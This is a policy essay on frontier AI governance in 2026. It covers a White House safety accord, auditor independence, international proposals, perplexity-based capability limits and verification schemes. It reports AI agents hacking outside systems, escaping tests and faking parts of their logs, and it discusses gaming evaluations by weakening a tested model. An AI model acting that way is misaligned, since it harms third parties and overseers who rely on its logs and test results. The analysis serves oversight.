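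The public knows about these events largely because companies chose to describe them, in varying detail. The company that Meta's model broke into, for example, remains unnamed. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is right, part of OpenAI's problem was that staff who saw the danger could not get anyone to act on it.

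### The four layers

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord alongside Trump, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 White House pledges, did not sign. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the document, which is about a page long without the signatures. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits.

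The first layer is internal controls. A company must monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It must also make sure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in Mascellino's paraphrase. This clause addresses the summer's incidents. Because it applies during training, it also covers models a company never releases.

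The second layer is an internal team that the company empowers to check that the controls work as intended and that any problems are fixed. Such a team could help with the kind of failure the New York Times described at OpenAI, but only if it can overrule the people who want to carry on. The accord does not give the team the right to stop a training run or delay a release.

The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the same controls work as intended. If a company designs its monitoring to alert staff within a day of a model reaching the internet, and the alerts arrive within a day, an auditor can accurately report that the controls work as intended, even though a day may be far too long. Unless the auditor can also judge the design, a company with undemanding controls will find it easier to pass than one with ambitious controls.

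A committee of independent directors forms the fourth layer. It oversees the people who run the controls, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. At some companies, the directors' independence is limited. For example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a director who seriously obstructed him could lose their seat.

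Banks arrange their checks in a similar way, with separate groups to run controls, test them and report to the board. This works best when the layers don't fail together. Suppose the internal team misses one fault in five, and so does the auditor. If they gather their own evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about one fault in 25. If the auditor relies on logs and summaries that the team has already accepted, both may miss the same faults, letting one in five through. The board committee can't catch those faults, because it depends on their reports. Shared logs are a danger here, since OpenAI's agents reportedly faked parts of their logs during the Hugging Face attack.

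The most demanding part of the Seoul commitments is that companies set a level of risk at which they would stop. The accord does not require this, and none of its four layers includes a report to the public or the government.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord creates no legal duty, and The News International noted that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. A signatory that fails to appoint an auditor would face the embarrassment of publicly breaking a promise to the president, but the accord does not provide for a fine, an investigation or a procedure for removing the company from the list.

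A company that breaks its promise could still face legal consequences under other laws. If it falsely tells customers or investors that it has an independent auditor, regulators or shareholders could accuse it of deception. If it writes the four layers into the safety framework that California requires, ignoring them could violate SB 53. These laws mostly punish false statements, so a company could avoid most of the legal risk by saying little.

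The administration has other ways to apply pressure. In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

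The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned all AI companies not to report incidents late, fix them inadequately or avoid responsibility for them, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They did not say what would happen to a company that delayed. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would fill a large gap in the accord, since regulators have complained about how they learned of the summer's incidents. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so reporting will presumably be voluntary as well.

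### The December deadlines and the missing author

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced what they had agreed.

| Layer | What the companies agreed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
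| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Dates make the accord much easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But as Stan pointed out, the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. The order of the steps is also awkward, because companies may hire an auditor a month before they have the standards the auditor is supposed to check them against. The board committees will probably hold their first reviews before any auditor has completed an assessment, so they will have to rely mainly on what the company's own staff tell them.

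The White House did not say who will write the minimum standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The most natural reading is that each company writes its own. In that case "minimum" would mean little, because there could be six different minimums, and a company could lower its own whenever it liked.

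The signatories promised to meet regularly and update safety standards and best practices as models improve, which might lead to a common standard. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord that could press the companies towards a shared text. SAFA could also write one. Any of these would take longer than the eight weeks between the December meeting and the deadline, so the first versions will almost certainly be company documents.

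The regular meetings also carry the same antitrust risk as SAFA. No statute authorises the accord, so the White House's approval may not protect signatories that agree to delay products.

### What makes an auditor independent

Outside scrutiny had become the most popular part of the response to the incidents. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) suggested in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the leaders of the top companies might agree that third-party accountability is the place to start. The accord requires the auditor to be independent but does not define independence.

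Two technology auditors objected to this. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by one of them, argues that a credible market for audits protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who would audit the auditors. Both would profit from rules that keep cheaper competitors out, and Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services of the kind the article recommends. They still have a point, because a company that needs only the words "external auditor" on its website has no reason to pay for a thorough one.

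An auditor's independence depends first on who chooses the auditor. Suppose three honest auditors would each have a 30% chance of finding a company's controls inadequate, and their judgements are unrelated. A company that picks one at random has a 30% chance of a bad report. If it can learn their likely views beforehand and hire the most favourable one, it gets a bad report only when all three would fail it. That reduces the chance to about 3%, even though every auditor is honest.

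American law deals with the same problem in financial auditing. After the Enron scandal, Congress made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. The accord already requires a suitable committee to oversee the auditor, and the companies could easily let that committee choose the auditor too.

How auditors are paid matters because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The risk grows with the share of the auditor's income that comes from one client. The accord has only six signatories, so a firm that specialised in auditing them would risk a sixth of its market each time it wrote a harsh report. A large general audit firm could afford to lose one AI company as a client but might not have staff who understand what they are auditing. METR takes no fees, though it depends on companies for access.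 Nguyen and colleagues proposed joint funding over several years, which would make an auditor's next payment depend less on any one report.

An auditor also needs access to original records, the systems themselves and the staff who run them. Access to staff is the hardest to guarantee, because employees have to believe they can speak freely. The News International reported that OpenAI had dismissed workers for mishandling sensitive data.

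A company can have good reasons to control how its secrets are shared, even with a trusted evaluator. But employees who hear of such dismissals may wonder whether they could lose their jobs for telling an auditor too much. SB 53's whistleblower rules might not protect them, because those rules do not cover reports to a private evaluator. A written agreement made before an audit starts could list what staff may tell the auditor and forbid punishing them for sharing it.

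The accord is weakest on public disclosure. The auditor reports to the board committee, and nobody has to publish the findings. The signatories nevertheless say the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International. An agency could read the sensitive details that a published report would have to omit. The public could at least learn the auditor's name, what the auditor examined, and whether the controls worked.

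Even an auditor with all of these protections would face a technical problem. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a bigger obstacle to judging how dangerous a model is than to checking a company's controls. An auditor can find out whether a test network was connected to the internet, or whether anyone read the alerts, without a mature science of alignment.

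### The argument over self-policing

Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The administration argues partly that companies can act faster than Congress. They signed the accord within weeks of the worst incidents, while Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety. Trump also does not want to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Sacks added that new rules were unnecessary because existing laws would punish companies that neglected security.

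The companies also have commercial reasons to act responsibly. Basu reported that Sam Altman had postponed OpenAI's public share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Investors and customers dislike a supplier whose products hack third parties. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage.

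Safety advocates reply to Sacks that existing laws apply only after the damage is done. That is mostly right, and it is a serious objection when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a lawsuit could not repair that kind of harm. Existing law may also be a poor fit for these incidents, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

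Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the White House meeting let the government show it was listening without giving up its view that regulation inhibits innovation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, made the more fundamental criticism that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines have not changed this, because they set when a company must have standards and an auditor but not how demanding either must be.

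The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Codifying the steps as written would make a missed deadline a violation, which would be real progress. But it would not answer Wheeler's objection, because companies would still decide what their controls were intended to do.

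## Proposals for international standards in late 2026

The White House accord is between six American companies and the US government, and it does not apply to developers in Paris or Shanghai. Between July and December 2026, heads of government, company leaders and company employees proposed standards that could apply across borders. Most want better testing, and many want serious incidents reported quickly. They disagree about who should lead and whether to limit how capable models become, and few explain how one country could check whether another was keeping its promises.

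### The Finnish-Norwegian call

In mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was calling colleagues abroad about AI. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products.

On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal with other leaders. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories point to AI systems that have got around testing safeguards and into real-world systems. They make three requests:

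- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

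The call oddly asks companies for "mandatory" testing, which only a government can impose. Companies can promise to test every model, but the call does not explicitly ask any government to require it by law. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the leaders as urging binding safety measures, which is a generous reading. The request for an institution is even weaker, since states would only "explore" it. It also depends on shared capability thresholds, which governments promised in Seoul but which do not exist yet.

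Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names, including European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and both Finland's president and its prime minister, so the signatories represent 20 countries plus the Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 plus the Commission, probably by counting Finland twice.

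The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. The signatories therefore govern few of the companies that build the strongest models, but a large part of the market. The Commission's support may matter most because the Commission already has legal powers over frontier developers.

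Australia announced its six planned duties for frontier developers seven weeks after signing the call. Several resemble requests in the call, but this is weak evidence that the call had any effect, because the intrusion into Australia's health statistics portal was reason enough to act.

### What the company heads told the Security Council

Two days after the call, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke.

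According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He also asked governments for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for warning each other about new vulnerabilities.

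Altman also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported. But OpenAI wants Washington to lead on global standards, and in July Altman favoured a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's inspectors work under agreements that the inspected countries have accepted. A forum led by the country with most of the leading companies would need similar agreements, and other countries would want to know whether its inspectors could inspect companies in the United States.

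Amodei's proposals came in three parts:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security

The weapons ban in the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, should be the easiest proposal to agree on because most countries have already agreed to something broader. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing biological weapons by any means, including AI. But the convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding verification collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A new ban would add little to the existing limits on states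 unless it came with the second part of Amodei's plan. It might do more about private groups. In 2004 the Security Council required every country to outlaw attempts by such groups to acquire biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it could in principle add duties for AI developers in the same way. Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto that.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as needed to make sure that each later technology it released was really safe, according to Newtalk's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026). This is broader than the company's February policy, in which it promised delay only when it had a clear lead or its competitors had strong protection. The speech did not amend that policy, so it is hard to know what Anthropic would do in a close race.

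Delangue was more sceptical of the other companies. OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, Hugging Face, in July, and he suggested making developers share full records of what their agents did. He thought the biggest danger was an "asymmetry" of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and wanted wider use of open models. His view supports sharing incident data but conflicts with any standard that keeps the most capable models closed. Hugging Face hosts open models, so he also has a commercial interest in their wider use.

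The speakers came closest to agreeing on incident reporting. It may embarrass a company but doesn't require it to delay anything, which is probably why the idea is popular. Deciding what to report is difficult. California's officials found that the Hugging Face attack did not meet their law's threshold, so two countries could both promise to report every serious incident and still disagree about whether that attack counted. Bengio asked for a shared reporting mechanism and a common definition of an incident, and the mechanism will not work well without the definition.

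### The calls to slow down

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already made a more ambitious request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July. They urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wanted the ability to slow down together, which is useful even to people who don't want to slow down yet. Without such tools, a government that decides progress is too fast can only slow its own companies and hope that others follow.

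Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its call for a slowdown. In the second part, published in November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

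The 90-day wait would have more effect as AI research got faster. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new generation with the help of the last. It produces about three generations a year without the wait and about two with it. If AI later cut the building time to 30 days, the company could produce twelve generations a year without the wait, but only three or four with it. However fast research became, the wait would allow at most four generations a year. But a company could avoid the wait by taking many small steps, none of which counts as "much stronger". To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that went through the wait.

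A wait in only one country would also reduce that country's lead. The two Chinese models that the AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks were only four to seven months behind. If American companies waited two or three months per generation and Chinese companies did not, a lead of that size would be gone after two to four generations. It might last longer if the followers partly depend on copying the leaders, but no government would want to rely on that. David Sacks raised a different objection, calling the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*.

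The proposals are easier to compare by whom they ask to act. The table gives only their main requests.

| | Companies | The US government | Many governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Test before release and give evaluators access | – | Common standards, shared incident reports, perhaps an institution |
| Altman at the UN | Build only what they can show to be safe | Lead the work on global standards (a separate OpenAI request) | Common measurements, incident reports, secure channels for warnings |
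| Amodei at the UN | Slow down when safety requires it (a promise for Anthropic) | – | A ban on AI-made bioweapons, verification, common tests |
| Employee letter | – | Back an international effort | Develop tools for pacing |
| Amodei's essays | Let evaluators work inside | Pass a law with a power to block training and a waiting period | – |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Agree on limits and show safeguards before passing them | – | – |

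### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

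Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and, before each token, gives a probability to everything that could come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is the perplexity, 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

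The measure needs no questions about weapons and no automated grader. Graders caused much of the trouble in the government institutes' joint tests. The measure is also predictable, because Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the average negative log probability falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. A company could therefore estimate before an expensive training run whether the model would cross a limit.

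Some of the problems are easy to fix. In the example, the model gave the passage a probability of 1/64. If another model gives the passage the same probability but splits it into six tokens, that model's perplexity is 2, although it predicts the text no better. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove the difference.

Getting a precise score is harder. In the 2020 study, ten times as much computing power cut the average by about 11%, which would lower a perplexity of 4 to about 3.4. Newer models may follow a different curve, but if small differences in the score represent large differences in investment, testers would have to agree very closely on the text and the method. The government institutes struggled to agree even on a school maths score.

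Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that relying on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is strong because a model's usefulness as an agent depends on much more than predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how long they can work on a task, how well they use tools and whether they detect their own mistakes. Perplexity is also an awkward way to compare AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people predicted text worse than even a fairly small model did. By this measure, AI passed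 human ability years ago, when it could not do most office jobs.

Companies normally want to look good on a test, but under a limit they would have a reason to game it by making their models look weak. Suppose the company in the example gives testers a version that halves the probability of every correct token, and keeps the original for its own work. The probabilities become 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the perplexity rises from 4 to 8. Testers might catch this if they could inspect the whole system, but not if they only received the scores.

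The third objection may be the most serious. If a limit applies only to predicting text, a company that reaches it can put its remaining computing power into reinforcement learning, which may make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions. OpenAI's measure could therefore encourage companies to move work to the stage of training that OpenAI was most worried about. OpenAI treated that stage as needing special care when it paused some of it in August.

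Perplexity might still be useful if companies combined a minimum perplexity with a limit on computing power for reinforcement learning and with tests of dangerous abilities, although this would be less simple than a single number. OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan by 5 December, a day after he published. The exchange is encouraging in one respect, since Kaplan released comparable figures from a rival and criticised the choice of measure without rejecting the idea of limits.

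### Washington and Beijing

A limit agreed only by American companies would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the US and Chinese governments take opposite positions on AI governance in public. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. China called for shared global governance at the same meeting, The News International reported (*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

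China has held this position since at least 2023, when it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for equal rights to develop AI and a larger role for the UN. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. It has joined neither the Finnish-Norwegian call nor the declaration France organised in November. One reason may be that China, like the United States, prefers institutions it helped to design.

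Each country's position serves its own interests, since a country that is slightly behind gains from rules that slow the leader, and the leader gains from having no rules. China's statements in favour of global governance are therefore weak evidence of what it would accept. Its willingness to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would be better evidence, and the same would apply to the United States if it came to support global governance.

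The two governments nevertheless reached a small agreement during Xi's state visit in late September to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026". Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, wrote that the Chinese statement gave few details. Neither government appears to have published an account of a November exchange.

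The understanding has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement included no mechanism for carrying it out. The incident channel provides a mechanism, but neither side has publicly promised to report anything through it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't sign an agreement to notify each other of nuclear accidents until eight years later. A government can also decline to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

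Even so, an incident channel could be valuable for events like the one in the summer. If an American company's agents escaped a test and attacked a Chinese hospital or power company, the Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether it was facing an accident or an attack by the US government. The US government could help by promptly sending the technical details, but only if the company had reported the incident, and such reporting is still mostly voluntary at the federal level.

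### Governments that fear exclusion

Many other governments worry more about never having a good AI model than about losing control of one. AI came up in 128 of the 194 national statements at the UN General Assembly in September, up from 5 statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from countries outside the Western AI powers and China.

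Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria was blunter, saying "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, and Türkiye wanted a UN convention. South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call but said that Africa must have a stake in the rules, linking this to the minerals the continent supplies. Argentina opposed any regulation of AI in advance, a position closer to Washington's.

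The fear of gatekeeping is reasonable. If a few countries agree that only companies with approved safeguards may train models above some level, they will also decide who can sell the most valuable models. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons was a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks by the countries that had them. More than fifty years later, many countries without nuclear weapons still complain that the nuclear powers have kept their promises poorly.

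The call seems to have been written with this in mind, since it includes a request that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. But a country can have access to evaluation without having a say in what the evaluators measure. In the institutes' joint tests, for example, Kenya wrote tasks that Singapore then ran under its own grading rules. An international body could do better by giving countries without frontier companies seats on the committees that choose the tests, money to run some of them, and early warning about weaknesses in models that their banks and hospitals use. In return, those countries can offer users, data centres and supplies of minerals, and a standard that most of them enforced at their borders would be expensive for a developer to ignore.

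### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and experts, most of them by video. Some of them signed a new voluntary text, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments were France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and five that had also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

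Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted only six governments but ten companies as signatories, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The declaration cites the Finnish-Norwegian call but is weaker on the points that made the call notable. The call mentioned mandatory testing, while developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. The call also urged states to consider an institution that could set and verify standards. The Paris signatories recognised the value of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help. The weaker terms were probably necessary to get companies to sign.

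Two of the promises are firmer. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, when the summer's incidents happened. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they keep that promise, outsiders could compare results from several countries without reconciling different reports by hand, though a common format would not make the tests themselves comparable.

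The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc's report noted that it has no shared risk limits. Both criticisms are correct. The declaration doesn't specify who will check the shutdown mechanisms or by when they must exist. Its supporters could answer that there will be several chances to add detail over the next year. Norway will make frontier safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The UK wants to use its G20 presidency the same year to produce a single set of global principles and standards, and Switzerland will host an AI summit in June.

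### Checking another country's promises

None of those meetings will produce a dependable limit unless countries can check that others are keeping it. They cannot do this by exchanging model weights, because that would give the models away. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since they must confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. From 2007 Britain and Norway worked together on an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. In November 2026 the same two countries issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance among other things.

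An information barrier for a perplexity limit could work as follows:

1. The developer registers a digital fingerprint of the model and the software that runs it. Any change to either would change the fingerprint.
2. Both countries then choose the test text, preferably text written after the registration date, so that the developer cannot have trained on it.
3. The model reads the text on a computer inside the developer's own building, which experts from both countries have examined.
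4. The computer reports only whether the perplexity is above the agreed minimum.
5. Inspectors later check at random that the model in use still has the registered fingerprint.

The other country learns almost nothing about the model except that it is within the limit. Including the software in the fingerprint also makes the halving trick harder, because the developer could not quietly switch the trick off after the test. Building a computer that both countries trust would be difficult, but it is mainly an engineering problem.

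A model that the developer never registers is a harder problem. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record the weights they are training, so that inspectors could compare a sample of these records with the developer's account of its training runs. If 1% of a developer's records broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

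This only works for chips that inspectors know about. Suppose a country has a million chips and hides ten thousand of them. As in the earlier example, the hidden chips could exceed California's training-compute threshold in under a year. The largest training runs use much more computing power than that, so cheating on this scale probably wouldn't produce the world's strongest model, but it could produce a dangerous one. An agreement would therefore have to include tracking advanced chips from the factory to the data centre. Few companies can make these chips, so they are easier to track than most technologies, but the number of uncounted chips grows each year without an agreement.

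Promises to report incidents are easier to check, because an outside organisation that is attacked may report it too. Countries could start with those promises and use the experience to build trust in more intrusive inspections. The risk is that capabilities may grow faster than trust.

### When somebody cheats

A voluntary agreement has no court and no fines, so the main penalty for breaking it is that the others stop keeping it. Whether this is enough to deter cheating depends on how soon they find out. The two-company game from the first section can illustrate this if two countries play it every month. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3 points a month. A country that cheats gets 4 points a month until the other notices, and both get 2 points a month from then on. If each country values next month's points at 90% of this month's, cheating that stays secret for *k* months is worthwhile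 when 0.9 to the power *k* is below one half, which first happens at seven months. Inspections every three months would therefore make cheating unattractive, but yearly inspections would not.

The numbers are invented, but they show why verification can partly replace punishment. They also depend on having many later months in which to retaliate. If half a year of secret work could give one country a lasting lead, perhaps because its AI had started improving itself, the other country's decision to stop cooperating would come too late to matter. This is the best argument for agreeing on limits before models reach that level, but it is also a reason a country that thinks it is close to that level might refuse.

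Countries could also retaliate against an honest country because a faulty test made it look like a cheat. Faults in the test environment were common in the government institutes' hacking exercises. If every suspicion ended cooperation, the agreement would not last long. Countries could instead respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then demanding an extra inspection, then suspending shared testing or chip sales, and only then abandoning the limit.

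They would also need a private forum for raising suspected violations. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could question the other about possible violations of their arms control agreements before accusing it publicly. The United States and China could use their new AI dialogue in a similar way, but they would first have to agree on at least one limit.
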